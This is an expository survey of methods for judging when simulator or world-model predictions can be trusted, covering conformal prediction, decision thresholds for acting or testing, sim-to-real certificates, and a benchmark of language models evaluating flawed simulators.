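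After acting, an agent can compare its model's prediction with its sensor readings. Researchers call the gap surprise. Measuring it requires no extra model, but it comes too late to prevent the action, and a large gap could mean that either the model or the sensor is wrong. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues assume the sensor is faulty and let a simulated car ignore the sensors whose readings produce the most surprise. This made driving more reliable when the researchers corrupted some of the sensors. An agent in a truly new situation would need to distrust its model instead.

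### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a record of past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect n cases that played no part in training, and measure the model's error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
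3. For a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

Suppose an agent has run 19 plans on a real robot and measured how far the robot ended up from the predicted position. In centimetres, the sorted errors are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 25. For 90% coverage, the agent uses the 18th smallest error, 17 centimetres, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the next plan is like the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted, so it will be within 17 centimetres at least 90% of the time. With only eight plans, the agent would need a ninth error to set the limit, so it could not give a finite range with 90% coverage.

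This range is equally wide for easy and hard plans. An agent can improve it by dividing each error by the ensemble's disagreement before sorting. If the ratio in position 18 is 4, a plan with a disagreement of 2 centimetres gets a range of ±8 centimetres, and one with a disagreement of 6 centimetres gets ±24 centimetres. This method uses the ensemble to rank plans by likely error, which it often does well, and uses real errors to set the width of the ranges.

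The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors are equally likely in any order. Consecutive moments of one run are too closely related to count as separate cases. Singh had 10,000 moments of robot data, but from only ten recordings. An agent also breaks exchangeability if it measures errors on ordinary plans and then applies the range to the best-looking of 1,000 plans, because it will favour plans whose results the model overestimates. It should measure errors on plans that the same planner has chosen, and measure them again if the planner changes much.

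Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. If the agent faces four times as many flat floors as stairs, a 90% range can cover 98% of flat-floor plans but 58% of stair plans.

Singh applied a similar correction to RWM-U's disagreement, using a separate multiplier for each number of steps. He fitted the multipliers on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth. The share of errors within one corrected standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the desired 68% at every number of steps. At 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. For models tested on recordings they had never seen, the multipliers worked in 72 of 180 checks.

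The same approach can produce a step count instead of a range. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, estimates how many steps ahead a model can predict before its error exceeds a limit, and uses past cases to correct that estimate. None of 50 checks found an estimate that was too long, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

### When the range includes everything

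A conformal range can be valid but useless. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, tests a network that identifies terrain for search-and-rescue robots. The network recognises what is in an image and doesn't predict the future, but conformal prediction works the same way, except that it gives a set of possible classes instead of a range of numbers. The researchers set the threshold using simulated images, then tested it on other simulated images and on photographs of a real copy of the simulated arena.

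Standard conformal prediction returned all five possible classes for every image, whether the target coverage was 80%, 90% or 95%. Such a set always contains the right answer but gives the robot no information about which class is correct. The same thing happened on the simulated images, so the move from simulation to reality does not by itself explain the result.

The cause was the network's extreme confidence. The method scores each case by ranking the classes by probability and adding up the probabilities until it reaches the true class. The network typically gave almost 100% to a single class, although it was right only about 60% of the time. The score was therefore almost exactly 1 whether the true class came first or last, and 87% of the scores were practically identical. The threshold fell among these scores, so it let in every class.

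A method called adaptive conformal inference avoided this. It makes the next set larger after a miss and smaller after a success, so it adjusts to the errors that occur. On the real photographs, with a target of 90%, its sets contained the right class 90.7% of the time and averaged 3.5 classes. With a target of 80%, they averaged 2.5 classes. But the method needs the right answer after each case, and a robot in a collapsed building may never receive it.

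Argüello Ron and colleagues also tested a network that labels only the parts of an image it is confident about. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.448 on simulated images to 0.035 on real ones, but it labelled only 1% of the real pixels, compared with 6% of the simulated ones. An agent that uses a calibration figure should also check how many cases the model left out.

### Why realistic video is a poor guide

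People trust a generated video more if it looks real. *Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) tested whether six video models also get the probabilities right. Its nine test scenes, such as dice, roulette wheels and balls falling through rows of pins, have known odds. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene, and another AI model read off the outcomes, agreeing with human readers about 93% of the time.

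Most models produced the most likely outcomes far too often. In every video from Google's Veo 3.1, the die landed on the same face. That result has a total variation distance of 5/6 from a fair die, the largest possible. No model was best on every scene. Odyssey, which published the test, also builds world models but did not include its own among the six tested.

These results also show a weakness in comparing random seeds. If a real robot falls in one of six attempts but the model always generates the most common outcome, all 32 simulated attempts will succeed. Because the outcomes don't vary across seeds, a signal based on their spread would miss the error. To detect it, an agent needs some real outcomes to compare with the simulated frequencies.

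Realism is also a poor guide to which action is best. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) used video world models to choose how a robot arm should push a block towards a target. It measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best available one, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The 22% of decisions with the most accurate-looking video had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. A system with visibly blurrier videos made much better choices than the standard model.

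Hansen and Wang found a similar result when they trained their world model further on ten unfamiliar tasks, using 50 recordings of random actions for each. The images became far more accurate, but planning with the model did not improve. The average score fell from 0.28 to 0.23, though with only three attempts per task, the fall may be due to chance. If image quality and planning were closely linked, such a large gain in image quality should still have produced some gain in planning.

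### Asking about actions the data lack

World models usually learn from recordings of somebody doing a task competently. Human drivers, for example, seldom swerve towards a barrier, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens when they do. A planner compares many possible actions, including ones no driver would take, and for those the model has to extrapolate. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the action-coverage gap. More recordings of the same drivers would hardly reduce it.

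Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, checks for this gap before the agent acts. For a planner that wants to take action a instead of an alternative b, it computes

certificate = [û(a) − û(b)] − ε̂ × coverage term,

where û is the predicted value of an action and ε̂ is the model's typical error on recordings kept out of training. If a and b make up shares p and q of the recorded actions, the coverage term is √(1/p + 1/q). Suppose the predicted advantage of a is 0.3 and the model's error is 0.1. If each action appears in half of the recordings, the coverage term is 2 and the certificate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so a still looks better after the allowance for error. If a appears in only 0.5% of them, the term is 14.2 and the certificate is −1.1. The agent then has no good evidence that a is better.

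An action passes if its certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the recordings cover well enough. In the block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. Some of this difference arises because the researchers pooled models trained on good and poor data. Within individual models, the correlation between certificate and regret was weaker (−0.40 instead of −0.67), but it was present in every model. The certificate also can't detect when a better action is missing from the recordings.

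CURE also helps an agent choose a remedy. When only 0.5% of the recordings showed the robot doing anything other than its default action, simulating more candidate actions did not help, because the model was wrong about them every time. Adding 300 recordings of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to about 0.3. The model's uncertainty was evidently a poor guide to which recordings it lacked, since adding 300 where it was most uncertain cut regret only to 0.38, while spreading 300 evenly over all actions cut it to 0.31.

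Ensembles worked fairly well for making cautious decisions. With the poorest data, a planner that used the pessimistic end of ten models' predictions had an average regret of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for CURE, which used one model, and 0.69 for the standard planner. In these tests the planner chose one action for a whole video. Errors would have more chances to build up in a plan with many separate choices.

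### Tests a world model should pass first

Oefinger and colleagues propose that a generative world model should pass a series of tests before anyone relies on it to evaluate a robot or car. The tests are arranged in levels, and each level requires the ones below it. They adapted the idea from the procedures engineers use to approve conventional simulators for safety work.

| Level | What the developers must show |
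|---|---|
| 0 | The video is coherent and stable |
| 1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| 2 | The predictions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the model refuses cases outside them |
| 3 | When a simulated run fails, investigators can tell whether the world model or the tested policy was at fault |
| 4 | Success in the model predicts success in reality within the stated conditions |

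Tests of the lower levels used two driving models, Vista and Epona, with 400 clips for each. A separate network inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from each generated video.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (Fréchet video distance, lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
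| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look slightly more real, but Epona follows commands much better. Both models score above the 12.5% expected by chance, so both pass level 1. Neither has been shown to pass level 2, because the last row compares the generated path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved. Two models are too few to show how often the model with more realistic videos is worse at following commands, and the videos came from two different set-ups.

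The proposal is sensible, but its upper levels will be hard to reach. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that level 2 requires reliably detecting cases outside a model's training conditions, which no general method yet does, and that level 3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce. They also call a generative model's sim-to-real gap immeasurable, but that is true only for cases that nobody can try in reality. Choromanski and colleagues measured the gap for their video model with real robot trials, the kind of evidence level 4 requires.

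Before it plans, an agent can run its own version of the level 1 test, similar to the test of co-folding models on altered proteins. If the model predicts that a car will stop just as quickly with the brakes released as with the brakes on, the agent shouldn't use that model to choose when to brake.

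## When to act, when to run a real test and when to hold back

An agent that has estimated its simulator's error must still choose whether to act on the simulated result, run a real test first, or hold back, which means keeping the present design or doing nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the simulation is to be right and what the agent could gain or lose.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

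Suppose the agent has to pick the best of several designs, and every prediction is within ε of the true value. Let w be the design with the highest prediction and b the one that is really best. Then

true(w) ≥ predicted(w) − ε ≥ predicted(b) − ε ≥ true(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because no design has a higher prediction than w. The chosen design w is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best design b, and it is that much worse only if the simulator overestimates w by ε and underestimates b by ε. If w's prediction is more than 2ε higher than every other, w is the best design, and no test of the designs can change the choice.

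An error common to all the designs cancels when they are compared, so ε only has to cover the part that varies. Suppose a simulator overestimates the strength of each of ten brackets by 27 to 33 newtons. With ε = 33, the formula allows a loss of up to 66 newtons. After subtracting the common error of 30 newtons, every prediction is within 3 newtons of the true strength, so the chosen bracket is at most 6 newtons weaker than the strongest.

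The common error matters again when the agent compares a simulated option with something real. The new bracket's simulated strength may be 20 newtons above the measured strength of the bracket already in use, even though the new bracket is actually 10 newtons weaker. Choosing whether to act or hold back often involves this kind of comparison. The 2ε limit also applies only if ε holds for every design in the search. An average error of 3 newtons isn't enough, because a search tends to select designs with larger errors.

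### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has a new design that passed in simulation. If the simulation is right, using the design gains 10. If it is wrong, using the design loses 40. Holding back gains and loses nothing. With probability p that the simulation is right, acting is worth on average

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L).

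A perfect test would let the agent use the design only when it works, which is worth 10p on average. The value of the test, which decision theorists call the value of information, is the difference between 10p and the best the agent could do on average without the test. At p = 0.85, acting without a test is worth 2.5 on average and having a perfect test is worth 8.5, so the agent should give up at most 6 for the test.

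Real tests are sometimes wrong. The last column below is for a test that catches three quarters of bad designs and never rejects a good one. At p = 0.85, 15% of designs are bad, and the test misses a quarter of those, or 3.75% of all designs. Acting only on a pass is worth 8.5 − 40 × 0.0375 = 7, which is 4.5 more than acting without the test.

| Probability that the simulation is right | Value of acting without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
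|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −10 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.98 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Tests are most valuable at the threshold, where the agent is least sure whether to act. If a perfect test costs 3, the agent should hold back when p is below 0.3, test when p is between 0.3 and 0.925, and act without testing when p is higher. The imperfect test at the same price is worth running only when p is between 0.65 and 0.9.

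A test has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how systems can use unreliable language models, discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A plan that passed this check was valid 59% of the time, compared with 55% before the check. With the stakes in the example, the agent should hold back at either rate, so the check is worthless. A program that applies the task's rules exactly would be worth 5.5 per plan.

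### Spending scarce tests

When a laboratory runs one test, it gives up others it could have run. It may be giving up more as AI produces more ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists about their use of AI and found that bottlenecks were moving towards physical experiments and validation. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, but adds that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

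When tests are scarce, an agent should compare them by value per day of testing. In the example, a perfect test is worth 6 for both the first design (p = 0.6) and the second (p = 0.85). If the first takes one day to test and the second takes three, the agent should start with the first, even though the second is more likely to work.

Working out these values for every candidate can be difficult, so some systems use a simpler rule. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, let a language model predict the results of laboratory recipes and run a real experiment only when its predictions seem unreliable. They use the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation, with the language model as the simulator. The uncertainty about a recipe then has two parts, the variance of the scaled language-model prediction, A, and the variance of the discrepancy, B. The system runs an experiment if

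B / (A + B) > 0.75.

With B = 4, the system runs the experiment when A = 1 (a ratio of 0.8) and relies on the prediction when A = 2 (a ratio of 0.67).

With the same number of real experiments, this method found better recipes than four other methods on six tasks. On one of these, a 14-setting task involving porous materials for separating xenon from krypton, it made about 2.7 predictions per real experiment. A threshold of 0.60 reduced this to 1.5 and gave worse results. Between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.85, scores varied about as much as they did between repeated runs, so the exact value within that range doesn't seem critical.

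The rule measures where the uncertainty comes from but not how much there is. With A = 0.01 and B = 0.04, the ratio is again 0.8, so the system runs an experiment even though there is little left to learn. The rule also leaves out what the agent could lose. The system partly makes up for this by considering only recipes that already look promising.

An agent that tests only doubtful cases will not notice if the simulator gets worse on high-confidence ones. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend also testing a random sample of high-confidence cases, and weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of being tested. Suppose an agent tests all 50 doubtful designs, of which 20 fail, and a random 20 of the 200 high-confidence designs, of which two fail. The raw failure rate is 22 out of 70, or 31%. But each high-confidence design tested represents ten, so the estimated failure rate for all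 250 designs is (20 + 2 × 10) / 250, or 16%.

### Actions that can't be undone

If the agent can reverse an action, it can often test the action on a small scale first. Suppose it can try a new scheduling rule on 5% of a company's servers, where a failure would lose 2 instead of 40. If the rule has an 85% chance of working (p = 0.85), the trial loses 0.3 on average. If the trial reliably shows whether the rule works, it is worth 6, because it avoids a 15% chance of losing 40.

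An irreversible action allows no such trial, and taking it removes the option of waiting for better evidence. If a perfect test result will arrive next month, an agent at p = 0.85 should wait unless the delay would lose more than 6. This is the same calculation as before, with the loss from delay counted against the test.

Repeated risks need more care. An agent that takes ten independent actions, each with an 85% chance of success, has an 80% chance of at least one failure. If it loses 40 with each failure, it still gains on average. But if one failure ends the project, the agent also loses everything it would have gained later, so 40 understates the loss. With a loss of 400, the probability of success needed to justify acting rises from 0.8 to 0.976. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rare enough, the agent would need about 120 independent real tests without a failure.

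For such actions, Samani and Atkeson recommend a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's estimates, such as a program that checks each plan against fixed rules or one that limits how far a robot can move. Such a safeguard works only for dangers that its own model covers. If no reliable safeguard exists and nobody can run enough tests, holding back is usually better.

### When the probability is wrong

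The threshold is only right if p is calibrated. The agent described earlier gave some designs a 90% chance of working when only 70% of them did. With the stakes in the example, it would expect to gain 5 per design but would lose 5 on average. A small error near the threshold does much less harm. If the agent estimates p at 0.82 and the true value is 0.78, it acts when it should hold back, but loses only 1 on average.

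An agent may also be unsure how reliable its simulator is. Suppose the simulator's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 75%. For a single decision, only the average of 85% matters, so acting is worth 2.5. But if the agent will use the simulator for 100 similar decisions, it should find out which figure is correct. At 95%, acting is worth 7.5 each time, and at 75%, the agent should hold back. Knowing the figure in advance raises the average value per decision from 2.5 to 3.75, a gain of 125 over 100 decisions. A set of real tests that measures the simulator's reliability can therefore be worth far more than a test of any single design.

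### When the real system has changed

A simulator that was accurate last year may be wrong today. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. The operator has fitted a simulator to old data and follows the policy that works best in it. Meanwhile, something the operator can't observe, such as demand, may have shifted. Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies:

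1. Keep following the simulator's policy.
2. Refit the simulator to the data that the current policy produces, and update the policy (passive adaptation).
3. Try other actions on any unit at any time (exploration).
4. Try other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period, and leave the rest alone (experimentation).

The four strategies differ in their budget, which is the largest simulated loss of reward the operator will accept from a trial. The budget is zero for the first two strategies, unlimited for exploration and finite for experimentation. Before a trial, the operator estimates the loss by running the refitted simulator with and without the trial and comparing the total reward. If nothing has changed and the simulator is correct, an experiment's expected loss is at most its budget, but the real loss can be larger if the simulator is wrong.

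Data from the current policy can miss a change because they contain no results for actions nobody takes. A shop that orders five sandwiches and sells all five doesn't learn whether it could have sold ten. In one of the paper's theoretical cases, the usual action always earns the same, while an alternative starts out worse but improves each day the operator doesn't use it. Suppose the alternative starts 10 behind and gains 1 per day. Over 101 days, the best time to switch is after day 55, which earns an extra 45 on each of the remaining 46 days, or 2,070 in total. Over 201 days, the best switch earns an extra 9,120, so roughly doubling the time more than quadruples the loss from never switching. Refitting the simulator doesn't help, because the data stay the same every day.

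Knowing how the system works can sometimes make up for missing data. Suppose demand at a shop is low, medium or high, and an order of ten would sell 3, 6 or 10 sandwiches. An order of five sells 3 when demand is low and all 5 otherwise. If the shop orders five each day and sells 4.4 on average, demand must be low on 30% of days. The other 70% could be any mix of medium and high, so an order of ten would sell between 5.1 and 7.9 on average. If ten is the best order at both ends of this range, or at neither, a test is unnecessary. If it is best at only one end, a test may be worth its price. Parikh and colleagues find that a test can also help when demand keeps shifting and refitting lags behind.

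They prove that the operator can't detect a hidden change without risking a loss. Someone has to take an action that scores worse in the simulator, and if nothing has changed, that action really is worse. A smaller budget therefore limits both the possible loss and the chance of discovering a change.

To see how much this matters, they simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days under different shifts in demand. When unsold stock could still be sold for several days, mistakes cost little, and no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive and the shift affected few machines, passive adaptation did best. If the current data didn't show the change directly, it earned 12 to 18% more than the original policy at all but the slowest shifts.

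Experiments were most useful when mistakes were expensive and demand rose at many machines. When the rise was hidden, the main experimenting strategy had a median gain of 72% over the original policy, compared with 51% for passive adaptation. Of two exploring strategies, Thompson sampling, which acts on a random guess at how the system works, gained 50%, and UCB, which favours actions it has seldom tried, gained 35%. If demand hadn't changed, the experiments cost about 2% of the original policy's earnings, while UCB cost 16 to 30% and Thompson sampling 87 to 96%.

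The comparison probably favors the experiments somewhat. The researchers tuned the main experimenting strategy on some of the cases in each group but used a single setting for each exploring strategy. Better settings might have reduced those large losses. The "real" machines were also simulated. The experiments' lead was smaller when demand kept reversing, and Thompson sampling did better when demand shifted very slowly.

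Using the simulator to choose the most promising experiment was no better than picking one at random, at least in the group with broad shifts and expensive mistakes. This is plausible because an outdated simulator is likely to be least accurate about the actions that have changed. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating the price.

### Guarantees from a few real trials and many simulated ones

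Before letting a robot work alone, an agent may need evidence that the robot succeeds often enough. Several methods provide this evidence by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones.

SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses pairs of trials in which the simulated and real robots start from the same position. In its basic form, it takes the success rate from many simulations and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulations. In 50 pairs, the real robot succeeds 30 times and the simulated one 39 times, a difference of −18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62%. If the nine extra simulated successes are the only disagreements, the standard error is 5.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone. The corrected estimate is more precise because the simulated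 results usually match the real ones. If they were unrelated, it would be less precise than the estimate from the real trials alone.

Pairs are hard to arrange if nobody can reproduce the real starting conditions in the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids the need for pairs by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. It builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which used simulator-guided bets to produce estimates without a guarantee.

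For each possible success rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that μ is wrong. Before each real trial the gambler chooses a stake λ. If y is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair and the gambler's money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out every μ for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

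The simulators only set the stakes. If they predict a 90% success rate and the gambler is betting against 50%, the paper's formula can give a stake of 1.6, so a success multiplies the money by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. After six straight successes the gambler has 34 units and rules out 50%. Eight successes and one failure would leave 22 units, which is also enough. If the simulators had wrongly predicted 10%, the gambler would have bet on failure and lost almost everything. The interval would then still include 50%, so it would be wider but still valid. After each trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fitted the results.

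The guarantee holds however bad the simulators are, as long as the real trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the robot will work. It also holds if the agent checks the interval after every trial and stops when it likes, which would invalidate most ordinary intervals. An agent that needs a success rate above 80% can therefore act once the whole interval is above 80%, hold back once it is all below, and keep testing while the interval includes 80%. Whatever the simulator, the agent needs at least 14 real trials before it can act, even if all of them succeed and it uses the largest permitted bets.

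In Chen and Weng's tests with artificial data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the methods they compared. The reduction was 32% with up to 30 trials and only 10% with up to ten, so the method helps least when real trials are scarcest. Many of the "simulators" were lists of possible averages and variances, with no model of the robot. On a humanoid robot, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well overall as much larger lists, though the physics versions narrowed the interval faster at the start. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the betting method and not from accurate physics.

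### Asking a person for help

When a robot is unsure what a person wants, asking can resolve the uncertainty more easily than running a test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model scores the possible next actions, and the planner keeps those above a threshold set from examples with known answers. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks for help if several do.

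KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use a world model to check this. Their robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A language model that can interpret video describes the outcomes in words, and another scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of these" as an extra option. The scores and a threshold then determine what the robot does:

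- If one movement passes, the robot carries it out.
- If several options pass, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of these" passes, it asks the person to guide its arm, and learns from the correction.

The threshold is useful only if the scores reflect real uncertainty. Suppose a person tells the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". A model given ten movements towards the right hole may confidently choose one of them. The researchers therefore ask the model to first list the possible meanings, including that the person is left-handed, and then score the options under each. With this method, the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions and still met its 85% target for including the right options.

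In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 16% when disagreement among several control programs triggered the request for help. With a block and two holes, the figures were 5% and 26%. But the guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. The threshold controls errors in choosing among predicted outcomes, not errors in the predictions, so if the world model wrongly shows the block going into the hole, the robot may attempt the movement without asking for help and fail.

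*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, which accounts for the fact that one doubtful movement can make later ones harder. *CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the number of questions by training the planner with the threshold in mind.

These methods let the user choose an error rate, but which rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. An overall success rate can also mislead. Suppose a robot's set of options includes the right one in 85 of 100 tasks. The robot asks for help in 50 tasks, and the set includes the right option in all of them, so all 15 errors occur in the 50 tasks it does alone. Its success rate in those tasks is 70%. If each success gains 10 and each failure loses 40, the robot loses 5 on average each time it acts alone, even though the overall rate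 of 85% is above the 80% needed to break even. The agent should therefore measure its success separately for tasks it does alone.

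## How well current agents judge simulation results

Before an agent decides whether to act, test or hold back, it has to estimate how likely a simulation is to mislead it about that decision. Chemists can base this estimate on past tests, but many simulators have no such record, so the agent has to rely on the simulator's code, documentation and output. In 2026, several teams tested how well language models do this. Two recent models did well on the most direct test. Most of the others did poorly, often even though they had found the fault in the simulator.

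### One flaw, two workloads

The most direct test is SIRIS, which Hwang and colleagues published in November 2026. In it, a model chooses among four designs for a service that runs a large language model on several graphics processors (GPUs). The best design has the shortest delay for slow requests, measured as the delay that only 5% of requests exceed.

The researchers treated a working simulator of such services as the reference and made flawed copies of it, each with one changed computation. One copy gives every pair of GPUs its own data link, although in the specified system a GPU's transfers share one network card. This copy can underestimate the delay when a GPU hands a half-finished request to another. The flaw may not change which design appears best when documents are short, because little data moves, but it can when they are long.

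The two problems in each pair share a flaw, four designs and a winner in the flawed simulator. Only the workload differs. The reference simulator has the same winner in the "upheld" problem and a different one in the "overturned" problem. The flaw changes the predictions in both problems. Seven flaws gave 29 pairs, or 58 problems. A model that always accepts the flawed simulator's winner, or always rejects it, can solve at most one problem in each pair.

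Thirteen models from OpenAI, xAI and Google tried every problem three times under each of three conditions:

- With no simulator, a model saw only the system's specification, the designs and the workload.
- With the flawed simulator, it also saw the simulator's code, cost measurements, settings, predictions and records of the simulated runs. Nobody told it that anything was wrong.
- With the reference simulator, it saw the same kinds of files without the flaw.

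The models could read and search the files but not run anything. After each first choice, the model was asked in a second message to review that choice and, if it had seen a simulator, to name any limitation that mattered.

If U is a model's accuracy on upheld problems and O its accuracy on overturned ones, its judgment J and disposition D are

J = (U + O)/2 and D = (U − O)/2.

Judgment (J) is the average accuracy, and disposition (D) shows which kind of problem the model handles better. A model that always accepts the flawed simulator's winner gets U = 100 and O = 0, so J is 50 and D is +50.

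Without a simulator, the models' judgment ranged from 20 to 37, when random guessing would give 25. With the reference simulator, twelve of them scored at least 97 and Grok 4.7 scored 90. Large differences appeared only with the flawed simulator, where the models' final choices gave these results:

| Model | U (%) | O (%) | J | D | Pairs solved, of 87 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
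| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 23 | 60 | +37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 59 | +40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
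| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved both problems in a pair in more than half of their attempts. Newer models in each family tended to do better. On overturned problems, six models did worse than random guessing because they usually accepted the flawed simulator's wrong winner.

GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 have almost the same judgment but make different mistakes. GPT-6 Sol keeps nearly all the correct winners and also accepts most of the wrong ones. Grok 4.7 catches more of the wrong ones but rejects almost a quarter of the correct ones. Which model is more useful depends on how often the simulator picks the wrong design. If that happens in a share q of cases, a model's expected accuracy is

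(1 − q)U + qO = J + (1 − 2q)D.

If 20% of the simulator's winners were wrong (q = 20%), GPT-6 Sol would choose correctly 83% of the time and Grok 4.7 would do so 73% of the time, which is worse than the 80% from accepting every winner. Grok 4.7 would outperform GPT-6 Sol only if nearly half of the winners were wrong. If 5% were wrong, even GPT-6 Astra would choose correctly only 92% of the time, compared with 95% from accepting every winner. These figures assume that U and O stay the same when q changes, which nobody has tested.

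### Finding the flaw and still choosing wrongly

Hwang and colleagues had another language model check whether each answer named the flaw. Across all thirteen models, 1,238 answers named it, but 319 of these (about a quarter) still chose the wrong design. In 190 cases the model kept the simulator's wrong winner, in 102 it rejected a correct one, and in 27 it replaced a wrong winner with another wrong design. The two best models' mistakes were mostly rejections of correct winners. For the eight models with loss measurements, rejecting a correct winner raised the delay in the simulated service by a median of 14%, and keeping a wrong one raised it by 24%.

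Many models hardly looked for the flaw at first. Before its first choice, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the changed code in only 7 of 174 conversations. When told to check the code against the specification, it did so in 173 and named the flaw much more often. It then solved 59 of 87 overturned problems, up from 34, but only 60 upheld ones, down from 76. Its judgment score rose from 63 to 68, and its disposition fell from +24 to about zero. GPT-5.6 Luna also found the flaw more often with the instruction, but its judgment score fell slightly. Part of the effect may arise because an instruction to check for a mismatch suggests that there is one.

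The review message had a similar effect. Twelve of the thirteen models became more balanced between the two kinds of problem, but their judgment improved by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 correct ones to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong. GPT-6 Astra restored 14 correct winners that it had at first rejected and lost one. The review gave no feedback, but models could open files they had skipped, so reconsidering may not explain all the changes.

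A more specific review question may help more. In a smaller experiment on ten of the pairs, models were also asked during the review whether the flaw affected some designs more than others, and were warned not to drop or keep the winner merely because a flaw existed. They then solved both problems in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 after the ordinary review. The added question is the right one when comparing designs, but ten pairs are too few to show how large the benefit is. Models that saw the simulator's predictions without its code or records solved both problems in only 3 of 120 attempts.

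### An answer key from another simulator

SIRIS is limited mainly because its correct answers come from the reference simulator, which is also an imperfect model. SIRIS also tested one workload on two real GPUs. Of four scheduling policies, the best for time until the first word of an answer was the one that both the flawed and the reference simulator had ranked first. The measurements did not show which policy produced the most words per second. No model improved real performance in either case by rejecting the policy a simulator ranked first.

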